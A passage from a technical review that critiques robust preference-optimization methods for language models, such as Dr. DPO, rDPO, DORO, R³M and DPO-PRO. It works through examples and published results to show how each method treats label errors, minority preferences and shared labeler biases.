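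Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with two comparisons, a correct one with $h=-0.1$ and a flipped one with $h=-1.0$. At $\beta'=0.1$ the weights are about 2 and 0, which raises the weighted sum of $h$ from −1.1 to −0.2 and so lowers the loss from 1.1 to 0.2. The worst case at that temperature would put almost all the weight on the flipped comparison and raise the loss to 2. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their weights qualify as a worst-case distribution.

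The confusion seems to come from how they define DRO. In an appendix, they describe its inner step as maximizing some criterion near a starting distribution, and say the criterion is traditionally a loss but can vary. They argue that ordinary DPO is also distributionally robust by this definition, because it looks for the policy with the highest reward near the reference model. But looking for a high reward does not guard against a worst case.

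The sign also undermines the method's guarantee. Wu and colleagues state that, given enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under any distribution in the ball, including an ideal one with every label correct. But their proof drops the minus sign in front of the logarithm, so it bounds the log-likelihood from above, not the loss. The recorded distribution is a counterexample to the stated bound. It is the center of the ball, whatever the radius, and in the batch above its loss is 0.54, which is higher than the Dr. DPO loss of 0.45.

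Dr. DPO is robust in the long-standing statistical sense that a few wrong data points cannot move its estimate far. But it doesn't protect users whose preferences are rare in the data.

### How a dissenting label loses its influence

Wu and colleagues derive a correct gradient, which contains two opposing factors. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice. In ordinary DPO, a comparison pushes on the policy's margin with a strength proportional to $1-p$, so dissenting labels push hardest. Dr. DPO multiplies this strength by $p^{1/\beta'}$, up to a constant shared by all comparisons in the batch. At the default $\beta'=1$, the strength is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero at $p=0$ and $p=1$. KLDPO at $\tau=1$ instead divides the DPO strength by $p$. When the policy gives a label a probability of 1%, the strengths before rescaling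 are 0.99 for DPO, 0.0099 for Dr. DPO and 99 for KLDPO.

Giving less weight to labels the policy considers unlikely protects the model when labelers make mistakes at random. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the policy already gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9, the flipped labels get 2.7% of the total weight under Dr. DPO and 69% under KLDPO.

The protection depends on what the policy learns first. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every $p$ is 0.5 and both methods weight all labels equally. A label counts as dissenting only after the policy has learned to predict the opposite choice. Random flips cancel out during this early phase, but errors that many labelers share would not. The policy could learn those errors first, and Dr. DPO could then suppress the correct labels.

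### The label-flip experiments

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH dataset, about 170,000 dialogues with human judgments of which reply is more helpful or harmless. They swapped the chosen and rejected replies at random in up to 40% of the training comparisons. The table shows the percentage of test labels that agreed with the trained policy's implied reward.

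| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO does better at every level of label flipping, but its advantage is already 2.6 points when no labels are flipped and never exceeds 4.1. Wu and colleagues take the gain at 0% as a sign that the original dataset already contains wrong labels. They may be right, but a real minority preference could produce the same gain, because a method scores higher on this measure of accuracy when it predicts what the majority prefers. If eight people in ten want consolation and two want a plan, a model that always predicts consolation is right 80% of the time, regardless of why the other two disagree.

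The researchers also asked GPT-4 to choose between each model's reply and the reply the labeler had preferred. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% with no flipped labels to 49.0% with 40% flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Flipping labels should not improve a model, and the paper does not explain the rise. It is unlikely to be a quirk of one comparison, because Dr. DPO's win rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%, when the researchers changed the sampling temperature. Another noise-correcting method, rDPO, improved slightly in the original test too. Perhaps the flips slow training that would otherwise go too far. Whatever the cause, the win rate is a poor measure of the damage that flipped labels do.

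Wu and colleagues also ran a test that they present as covering ambiguous data. They masked or replaced up to 15% of the tokens, and Dr. DPO stayed 0.4 to 1.8 points ahead. Garbled text is hard to judge, but that differs from the ambiguity in the stressed worker example, where both replies are clear and people want different things.

### One scale for both methods

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had already put both kinds of weighting into one formula:

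$$\tilde R(t;\theta)=\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\ell_i(\theta)}\Big)$$

The formula's gradient weights each data point in proportion to $e^{t\ell_i}$, where $t$ is the tilt. The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as $t \to 0$, the largest loss in the data as $t \to \infty$, and the smallest as $t \to -\infty$. KLDPO's weights correspond to $t=1/\tau$, and Dr. DPO is the formula at $t=-1/\beta'$.

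The middle column of the table uses the example losses of 0.3 and 1.5. The last column is for the ten people who judged the same two replies, and shows the reward gap that minimizes the tilted loss. For any tilt $t$ above −1, this gap is $\log 4/(1+t)$.

| Tilt | Dissenters' share of the weight | Reward gap after eight votes to two |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (Dr. DPO, $\beta'=0.5$) | 2% | grows without limit |
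| −1 (Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$) | 7% | grows without limit |
| −0.5 (Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$) | 12% | 2.77 |
| 0 (DPO) | 20% | 1.39 |
| 0.5 (KLDPO, $\tau=2$) | 31% | 0.92 |
| 1 (KLDPO, $\tau=1$) | 45% | 0.69 |
| 2 (KLDPO, $\tau=0.5$) | 73% | 0.46 |

At Dr. DPO's default setting, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs, just as DPO would if all ten people had chosen the consoling reply. The method can therefore turn an eight-to-two split into near certainty.

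Li and colleagues show that tilting the loss in either direction can be useful. To study careless labelers, they simulated 100 annotators labeling small photographs. Twenty always gave the correct label and eighty answered at random. When they applied a tilt of −2 to each annotator's combined loss, the classifier reached 82.5% accuracy, as high as when they removed the random annotators. This works even though the careful annotators are a minority, because random answers contain no pattern for the model to learn.

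For a class of models that includes logistic regression, raising a positive tilt $t$ provably never increases the largest loss and never decreases the average loss. An experiment on credit data compressed the records of people with more and less education into a few numbers each. A tilt of 200 made the error almost equal for the two groups, and a tilt of 10 narrowed the difference less. So a developer who raises the tilt accepts a worse average to get a better result where the model does worst.

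### Why one cannot simply do both

A developer may believe that some dissenters made mistakes and others have different needs. Applying both methods at the same temperature doesn't help, because the weights cancel ($e^{\ell}\times e^{-\ell}=1$) and the result is ordinary DPO. Any formula that sets the weight from the loss alone must give equal weight to a mistake and a minority preference with the same loss.

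Additional information can remove this limit. Li and colleagues use a negative tilt within groups and a positive tilt between them, which suppresses isolated errors but protects any group with a high loss overall. They tested this on a biological dataset where the rare class was outnumbered 20 to 1, and randomly reshuffled 30% of the labels. Accuracy on the rare class was 24.0% with ordinary training and 77.8% with the double tilt. Accuracy reached 80.6% when they simulated ten annotators, three of whom answered at random, and used the annotators' identities as well as the classes.

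A method derived from DRO that does not suppress dissenting labels raised accuracy on the rare class from 50.3% to 62.2% when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, its accuracy was 5.1%, far below that of ordinary training.

The double tilt would require the ten people in the running example to be sorted into groups. If the two who chose the practical reply formed a group, the negative tilt would apply only within that group, where neither of them dissents. If the data contains only the ten marks, the method has no groups to use.

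### Discarding some dissent and protecting the rest

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) try to protect neglected groups and limit the influence of wrong labels, without knowing who belongs to which group. They start from conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data. If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR, so lowering it protects them all. Because wrong labels also collect in the worst share, Zhai, Dan and colleagues assume that mistakes have even higher losses than members of neglected groups.

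To show the damage, they used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They trained a model, removed the 200 cases with the highest losses and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of 5,049 cases. DRO was erratic and less accurate than ordinary training on the full data, but stable on the reduced data. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training got slightly worse and DRO got much worse. The flips are good evidence that wrong labels harm DRO, but the removal is weaker evidence because a case with a high loss can be a correct record of an unusual person.

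DORO takes an outlier fraction $\varepsilon$ and a minimum group size $\alpha$, and repeats these steps:

1. It computes the losses in a batch and sorts them.
2. It discards the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses.
3. It computes the DRO loss for groups of size $\alpha$ on what remains, and updates the model.

In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons, 80 express the majority's preference and have a loss of 0.3, 15 express a minority's preference and have a loss of 1.5, and 5 are mistakes with a loss of 3. With $\alpha=0.15$, CVaR trains on the 5 mistakes and 10 of the minority's comparisons, so a third of the weight goes to mistakes. DORO with $\varepsilon=0.05$ discards the mistakes and trains only on the minority's comparisons. If the mistakes also had a loss of 1.5, DORO would discard 5 of the 20 dissenting comparisons roughly at random, and about a quarter of the rest would still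 be mistakes. If the minority's comparisons had higher losses than the mistakes, all 5 that DORO discards would be the minority's.

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA (recognizing blond hair in photographs of faces) and CivilComments (recognizing toxic online comments). The table gives the worst group's accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | Chi-squared DRO | Chi-squared with DORO |
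|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO improves on DRO in every row, though the confidence intervals overlap for chi-squared on CelebA and for both versions on CivilComments. It also made training on CelebA steadier from one pass through the data to the next.

The two numbers that DORO requires, $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, are hard to interpret. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, but both versions of DORO worked best at $\alpha=0.25$, roughly thirty times that share. The best $\varepsilon$ was 0.005, which the researchers guess is close to the true share of outliers. In several experiments they used 0.01, so DORO discarded more data than the smallest group contains. They also chose the final models by worst-group accuracy on a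 validation set, which requires group labels, and they found no satisfactory way to choose models without them.

Their theory shows how the two numbers constrain each other. If $M$ bounds the root-mean-square loss on clean data, the worst group's loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO risk and

$$\frac{3M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

The assumption about $M$ already limits the loss of any group of size $\alpha$ to $M/\sqrt{\alpha}$. The theorem can improve on that bound only if $\alpha$ is more than about nine times the outlier fraction $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%, the theorem doesn't improve the bound for groups below roughly 4.5% of the data, and CelebA's smallest group is far below that.

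### Separating corrupted data from changed users

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, argue that much earlier work confuses corruption, which happens before training and makes the data differ from the population that supplied it, with shift, which happens afterwards and makes the eventual users differ from that population. They propose checking that any method meant to handle both reduces to ordinary learning from corrupted data when there is no shift, and to ordinary DRO when there is no corruption.

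Some methods fail the first check because they enlarge the ambiguity set to cover corruption. As the allowed shift goes to zero, the adversary in such a method can still drop the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with the lowest losses and keep the rest, including outliers. The paper calls this the opposite of robust estimation. It says DORO addresses both shift and corruption, but criticizes its guarantee for not recovering the classical results when there is no shift. The guarantee is also for the exact minimizer of the DORO risk, and nobody has proved that the batch algorithm gets close to it.

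Their own solution uses a Wasserstein ball with $p=1$ in which the adversary may change a data point's features but not its label. For losses such as logistic regression, the worst case over this ball equals the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the model's coefficients. The penalty does not depend on the data, so outliers cannot inflate it. The average loss still includes corrupted data, so the algorithm uses a robust estimate of the mean at each step. If an adversary has replaced a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the number of samples needed grows roughly as the number of features divided by $\varepsilon$.

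A Bradley-Terry reward that is linear in fixed features is a logistic regression, so the result could apply to simple reward models, but it does not cover training a whole language model. It also avoids the conflict between the two tilts by dropping the positive one. The penalty narrows reward gaps in general and gives no extra weight to high-loss comparisons, so the two people who chose the practical reply gain no influence from it.

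## What do label-noise corrections assume about human error?

Dr. DPO gives dissenting labels less weight without modeling how mistakes arise. Label-noise corrections start with a model of how labelers' true preferences relate to the labels they record. *RE-PO* (2026) objects that standard training treats all labels as equally reliable, although labelers make errors, follow inconsistent instructions, differ in expertise, and sometimes make little effort or are hostile. The simplest corrections still treat all labels as equally reliable, but they allow for the possibility that any label is wrong.

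### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose a labeler's true choice goes into the record correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways to build this number into DPO. Let $\ell_+$ be the DPO loss of a label as recorded and $\ell_-$ the loss of the opposite label:

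$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_++\varepsilon\,\ell_-\qquad\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{deb}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+-\varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The first is conservative DPO, which practitioners already used. It is a form of label smoothing because it treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of as certain. The second is the debiased loss, which the researchers call robust DPO (rDPO). Its average over the random flips equals the DPO loss on the true label. Let $\ell$ be the loss of the true label and $\ell'$ the loss of its opposite. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is correct, and the numerator of the debiased loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell-\varepsilon\ell'$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is flipped, and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell'-\varepsilon\ell$. The $\ell'$ terms cancel in the weighted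 sum, leaving $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell$, and dividing by the denominator, $1-2\varepsilon$, gives $\ell$.

The two losses use the same estimate of human error but move the reward in opposite directions. The table shows the reward gap that minimizes each loss when eight labelers choose the consoling reply and two choose the practical one.

| Flip rate | DPO | Conservative DPO | Debiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|
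| 0.05 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.75 | grows without limit |

If $s$ is the recorded share, the debiased loss fits the probability $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With a flip rate of 0.1 and a recorded share of 80%, that is 87.5%, which random flips would turn into 80%. Conservative DPO fits $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)s$, or 74%, as if another tenth of the recorded labels had been flipped. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that flips already pull the probabilities learned by ordinary DPO toward one half, by $2\varepsilon$ times their distance from it. Conservative DPO pulls them further. The first row of the table covers the labeler Christiano and colleagues assumed, who answers at random 10% of the time and is therefore wrong 5% of the time. The debiased gap there is again $\log 5$.

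Conservative DPO makes more sense than the debiased loss when each pair has only one label, which is common. For a recorded choice with probability $p$, DPO pushes the margin up with strength $1-p$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. Conservative DPO pushes with strength $1-p-\varepsilon$, so it stops at $p=1-\varepsilon$. The debiased loss pushes with strength $1-p+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which stays positive even at $p=1$, so it needs other, similar comparisons to limit the margin.

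Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies, the estimation error of their method is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, $d$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. A developer needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 0.1, and 25 times as many at 0.4, to get the same bound as with no flipped labels. More data can therefore make up for random error at any flip rate below 0.5.

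The theorem assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice the researchers tune it by cross-validation. Liang and colleagues cite studies that estimate preference noise at between 20% and 40%. With a flip rate of 20%, the debiased loss treats the choices of both people who chose the practical reply as mistakes.

### Errors that favor one side

People may also err more in one direction than the other. Let $\varepsilon_p$ be the flip rate when the first response is truly better and $\varepsilon_n$ the rate when the second is. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that this case reduces to equal flip rates, as Liang and colleagues had asserted in a sentence. The argument runs as follows:

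1. Swapping the two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the reward difference between the chosen and the rejected response.
2. One can therefore swap each comparison with probability one half without changing the training problem.
3. After the swaps, the first response is the better one half the time. If it was the better one in a share $\pi$ of the original comparisons, the flip rate is now $\pi\varepsilon_p+(1-\pi)\varepsilon_n$ whichever response is better.

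In their illustration $\pi=0.8$, $\varepsilon_p=0$ and $\varepsilon_n=0.5$, so the common rate is 0.1.

The reduction works for a labeler who tends to pick whichever reply comes first, provided the order was random when the labeler saw it. It fails for the researchers' motivating example, a labeler who favors GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's reply always comes first, 60% of people truly prefer the other reply, and 40% of that majority's votes flip to GPT-4. GPT-4 then receives 40% plus 24%, or 64%, of the recorded votes, and swapping the replies afterwards does not change that count. Yet the common flip rate would be 0.24, and random flips at that rate would leave the other reply ahead with 55%. The results differ because the errors still depend on which reply is which, even after the two flip rates are averaged.

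For errors that really are random, Nishimori and colleagues recommend a symmetric loss, meaning one for which $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. Its expected value under flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon K$$

For any flip rate below one half, the reward that minimizes the noisy loss also minimizes the clean loss, so the developer does not need to know the rate. A reward that ranks responses correctly is provably enough to make the trained policy better, on average, than the reference model.

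A symmetric loss learns only the ranking. Its minimum lies at an infinite reward gap whether the vote is eight to two or fifty-one to forty-nine. The sigmoid loss $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$ is symmetric, and its average is one minus the average probability that the policy gives to the recorded choices. Dr. DPO at its default setting minimizes the negative logarithm of that average probability, so on a full dataset the two methods have the same solution. This gives Dr. DPO a sounder justification than the worst-case argument of Wu and colleagues, but only for random errors.

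### A few errors of any size

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the common flip rate. Most labels follow Bradley-Terry, and a few deviate from it by arbitrary amounts, whether from bias, inexperience or malice. Their method, R³M, gives every comparison its own perturbation $\delta_i$:

$$\min_{r,\delta}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(m_i+\delta_i\big)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|\delta_i|$$

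Here $m_i$ is the reward margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. A positive $\delta_i$ accounts for a surprising label without changing the reward, and the penalty $\lambda$ on positive values makes many $\delta_i$ exactly zero.

The training algorithm handles one comparison at a time and puts the penalty on the same scale as that comparison's loss. It sets $\delta_i=\max\{0,\;\log(1/\lambda-1)-m_i\}$ and then updates the reward model. Each label then pushes on the margin with strength $1-p$ or $\lambda$, whichever is smaller, so no label's influence exceeds $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$, the labels from the two people who chose the practical reply each push with strength 0.1, and the reward gap settles at 3.66 instead of 1.39.

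The theory requires errors to be rare. Bukharin and colleagues bound the squared error of the rewards by a multiple of $(s+N)/n$, where $s$ is the number of corrupted labels and $N$ the number of separate rewards to estimate. If $s$ is a fixed share of the data, such as one label in ten, the bound does not fall to zero as the data grow. The theorem is also of little use for judging R³M itself, because it sets $\lambda=1/n$ in the formula above. At that value, raising a $\delta_i$ always adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so every estimated $\delta_i$ is zero and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards. So the theorem shows that a few errors do little harm in this setting even without a correction.

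The experiments are more informative. The researchers trained simulated robots on preferences from simulated labelers with three kinds of fault. Stochastic labelers follow Bradley-Terry with extra randomness, so they err mostly on close calls. Myopic labelers give too little weight to the early part of a clip. Irrational labelers get the clearest cases wrong, which the researchers simulated by reversing the labels of the pairs with the largest true reward difference in each batch. R³M beat ordinary training in almost every setting. With the most random stochastic labelers, for example, a running robot's score rose from 0.79 to 0.89, where 1 is the score of a robot trained on the true reward.

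The table gives the scores with irrational labelers, with ordinary training first and R³M second.

| Share of labels reversed | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

Both methods fail when the wrong labels are the clearest quarter of the data, meaning the comparisons with the largest differences in reward. The share of errors cannot explain this, because three-quarters of the labels are still correct. But the errors all point the same way, against the difference in reward, and a reward model can learn that pattern.

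Bukharin and colleagues also applied R³M to DPO with a 7-billion-parameter model and two public datasets, without adding label errors. Claude 3 compared the replies with those of the reference model, and R³M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are only suggestive. R³M gave a positive perturbation to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels, which the researchers read as a sign that the summary data contain more errors. But both shares depend on the penalty $\lambda$, since lowering it marks more labels. Claude disagreed more often with the marked labels, which could mean that they were mistakes or that those labelers had unusual tastes.

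Flipped labels are hard to find by their loss when true preferences are nearly even. ROPO alternates between training and discarding the comparisons with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues calculate when the DPO loss is sure to separate correct labels from flipped ones. If people truly prefer the better reply 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values. Liang and colleagues designed a different loss partly for this reason.

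### Uncertainty that follows disagreement

Kim and colleagues, whose adversary may change only the preference probability, don't try to identify errors. Their method, DPO-PRO, lets the adversary move a pair's recorded share $q$ by up to

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

in whichever direction raises the loss, without leaving the range from 0 to 1. At $\rho=0.04$ the shift is 0.10 when labelers split evenly, 0.06 when nine in ten agree, and zero when all agree. For the eight and the two it is 0.08, which lowers the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.94. If the recorded majority is below about 60%, the adversary can bring the pair to an even split, and the best reward gap is zero.

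Because the worst case has this simple form, DPO-PRO adds almost no computation. The robust loss equals the DPO loss plus the shift times the size of the reward gap, so DPO-PRO penalizes confidence most where labelers disagree.

The formula has the same form as a standard error. When $n$ people vote independently, the standard error of the share is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, so $\rho=0.04$ allows for one standard error in a poll of 25. That fits chance variation in who answered better than it fits the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues want to guard against. Everyone can make the same persistent error, and the allowed shift is then zero. Zero is too small even for chance variation, because when ten out of ten people agree, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows for up to 26% of the population disagreeing.

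A more common problem is that each pair has only one label. One vote makes $q$ either 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO treats the label as certain and reduces to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ if a developer still wants protection, which assigns every pair the same uncertainty. Otherwise the method needs several votes per pair or a score from an automated judge. With a judge's score, $q$ describes the judge's uncertainty.

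They tested the method on UltraFeedback, a large public dataset. They treated a reward model's probability $q^*$ as the true preference and trained a small language model on $q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)q^*+\alpha(1-q^*)$. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's replies that the reward model scored above the dataset's preferred reply.

| Method | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
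| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does better at every noise level on this measure, but DPO and Dr. DPO both do better at $\alpha=0.3$. With GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, DPO and Dr. DPO also did better at $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.3$, and DPO-PRO did better only at 0.6. That last setting is unusual because it reverses the majority on every pair, turning a true preference of 90% into 42%. This reversal gives an advantage to a method that learns less from its labels.

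The design also favors DPO-PRO because the added noise appears in $q$ as uncertainty, which the method responds to. At $\alpha=0.3$, even a certain preference enters training as 70%, whereas a single mistaken label shows no sign of uncertainty.

The second test came from a maternal health program in India that has too few staff to call every participant. A language model had to write a scoring rule that gave priority to a requested group, such as young mothers with low incomes. To obtain $q$, an automated judge compared the results of each pair of candidate rules ten times. Without added noise, the win rates were 55.0% for DPO, 40.0% for Dr. DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. At $\alpha=0.3$, they were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. The paper does not explain why both robust methods improved so much when the preferences became less accurate, and without an explanation, the 63.9% is weak evidence of robustness.

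### Errors that depend on the content

A flip rate that does not depend on what the labelers are reading is convenient but implausible. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, call the assumption "ungrounded" and estimate a separate flip probability for every pair. Their method, FA-DPO, predicts this probability from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the policy's implied rewards. The loss is $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)p+\varepsilon_x(1-p)\big)$, where $\varepsilon_x$ is the predicted flip probability. If that prediction is accurate, the loss has the same minimizer as training on clean labels.

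FA-DPO models how difficult a pair is to label, but not labelers' biases. For example, it can learn that labelers make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they prefer long responses, because its features are averages and absolute differences, which stay the same when the two responses are swapped. The researchers chose such features because the order in a corrupted pair may be wrong.

In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) include a similar kind of noise in their tests, with labels more likely to be flipped when the true reward gap is smaller. If a careful labeler would choose the better reply 80% of the time, one half as sensitive to that gap would choose it 67% of the time. Even very insensitive labelers choose the better reply more than half the time, so enough labels will still reveal it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also object that a label applies to a whole response, while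 an error may be in one phrase of an otherwise good answer. PORT therefore weights individual tokens, which limits the damage from a wrong label but does not identify which labels are wrong.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested what happens when errors consistently favor one kind of response. They trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter model on the same dialogue data as Wu and colleagues, and flipped labels either at random or by length, so that shorter responses appeared better. With random flips, Dr. DPO again outperformed DPO throughout. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly when the flips depended on length.

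| Labels flipped by length | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Dr. DPO is far ahead at 10%, but from 20% on it falls below both DPO and the 50% that guessing would achieve. This is probably because the errors are shared, so the policy learns "shorter is better" early and Dr. DPO then suppresses the correct labels.

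Dr. DPO's accuracy falls steadily and by a large amount, though there are two caveats. DPO's accuracy rises between 10% and 20% flipped labels, which suggests that single results are noisy, and Dr. DPO competes with the researchers' own method, GAPO. GAPO gives less weight to comparisons whose margin drops most when the model's parameters move slightly in an unfavorable direction. With 20% of the labels flipped by length, it reached 58.3%, the best of the three methods, but with 40% flipped it only equaled DPO's 52.0%. GAPO is also a poor detector of errors. In a test with 20% random flips, 30.1% of the labels were flipped in the fifth of comparisons that it weighted least, so most of those labels were correct.

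### Biases that labelers share

In those tests the researchers created the bias and knew which labels were wrong. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, ask what votes alone can reveal about a bias. A response either has some attribute, such as being long, or lacks it, which they write as $a(y)=1$ or $0$. Labeler $k$ has a personal bias $\theta_k$ toward the attribute and judges responses by

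$$r(x,y)+\theta_k\,a(y)$$

instead of by their quality $r(x,y)$. Now add any constant $c$ to the quality of every response with the attribute, and subtract $c$ from every labeler's bias. The sum stays the same for every labeler and every response, so every vote stays equally likely. The researchers prove that, as long as shared comparisons link the labelers, votes determine how much more biased one person is than another but not how biased they are on average. Ten labelers who all favor long replies by the same amount produce exactly the votes of ten unbiased labelers judging replies whose length makes them better.

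Moving $c$ from bias into quality multiplies the trained model's odds of giving a response with the attribute by $e^{c/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 for $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. Ferrara and colleagues' method, BA-DPO, trains the biases together with the policy, starting with zero bias and the reference model as the policy. In their experiments, this kept the attribute about as common as in the reference model. A developer can instead specify a target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of $c$ normative because the labels do not determine it.

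The first experiment added a signature to the end of every response in a dataset, using first names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated labelers voted on pairs of responses, with an average bias of about 1 in log-odds toward female-coded names and toward Black-coded names. At that strength, a labeler choosing between two equally good responses picks the one with the favored name 73% of the time. DPO amplified the gender bias in the smaller of two language models, raising its probability of signing with a female-coded name from 0.50 to 0.96. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift, depending on the attribute and model.

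Group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, removed only 4% to 18% of the bias. If every group has the same bias, no mixture of them is unbiased. One of the three groups had the opposite bias on ethnicity, and the reduction was largest for that attribute, at 18%.

BA-DPO's success depends on two conditions the researchers built into the data: names are unrelated to quality, and the reference model used them about equally. Real attributes don't fit these conditions as neatly. The second experiment used about 31,000 judgments that 227 people had made of real responses, and the researchers treated length as the bias. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, and BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. Some of those longer answers were presumably better, so nobody knows whether half was the right amount to remove. Group DRO left the answers slightly longer than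 DPO did.

The developer also has to name the attribute in advance. A bias that nobody names stays in the model, and correcting a different bias can strengthen it. When the researchers applied an existing length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% of them used formatting such as headings and bullet points, compared with 62% under DPO.

### A mistake that nine labelers in ten make

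Suppose labelers compare a confident reply that contains a factual error with a correct but plain one. Nine of ten miss the error and choose the confident reply. The table shows the reward gap in favor of that reply under each correction.

| Method | Reward gap in favor of the wrong reply |
|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 |
| Conservative DPO, flip rate 0.1 | 1.52 |
| Debiased loss, flip rate 0.1 | grows without limit |
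| Symmetric loss | grows without limit |
| R³M, $\lambda=0.1$ | 4.49 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.04$ | 1.66 |

All of them favor the wrong reply, and three favor it more strongly than DPO does. The debiased loss treats the one careful labeler's choice as the expected 10% of slips, and R³M gives that label a positive perturbation. Conservative DPO and DPO-PRO make the model less confident but still rank the wrong reply higher. DPO-PRO would need a radius of at least 1.8 to reach an even split, and if the careful labeler had also missed the error, no radius would be large enough.

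If the flip rate is below one half, the majority label is correct whenever enough people vote on the same pair. Chowdhury and colleagues and Nishimori and colleagues explicitly require this. FA-DPO allows a predicted flip probability above one half, which would reverse the label. But it has to infer from the same votes that most people were wrong, and its proof that the flip model converges assumes that the policy's preferences are already correct. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased. That would work for factual errors, where an expert can check the answer, but for length, tone or politeness, the developer would first have to decide whose preferences count as unbiased.

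## Can the data tell a mistake from a real difference of preference?

The debiased loss needs a flip rate, which cannot be estimated from votes alone because a minority with different tastes can produce exactly the same votes as random mistakes.

### One vote share, three populations

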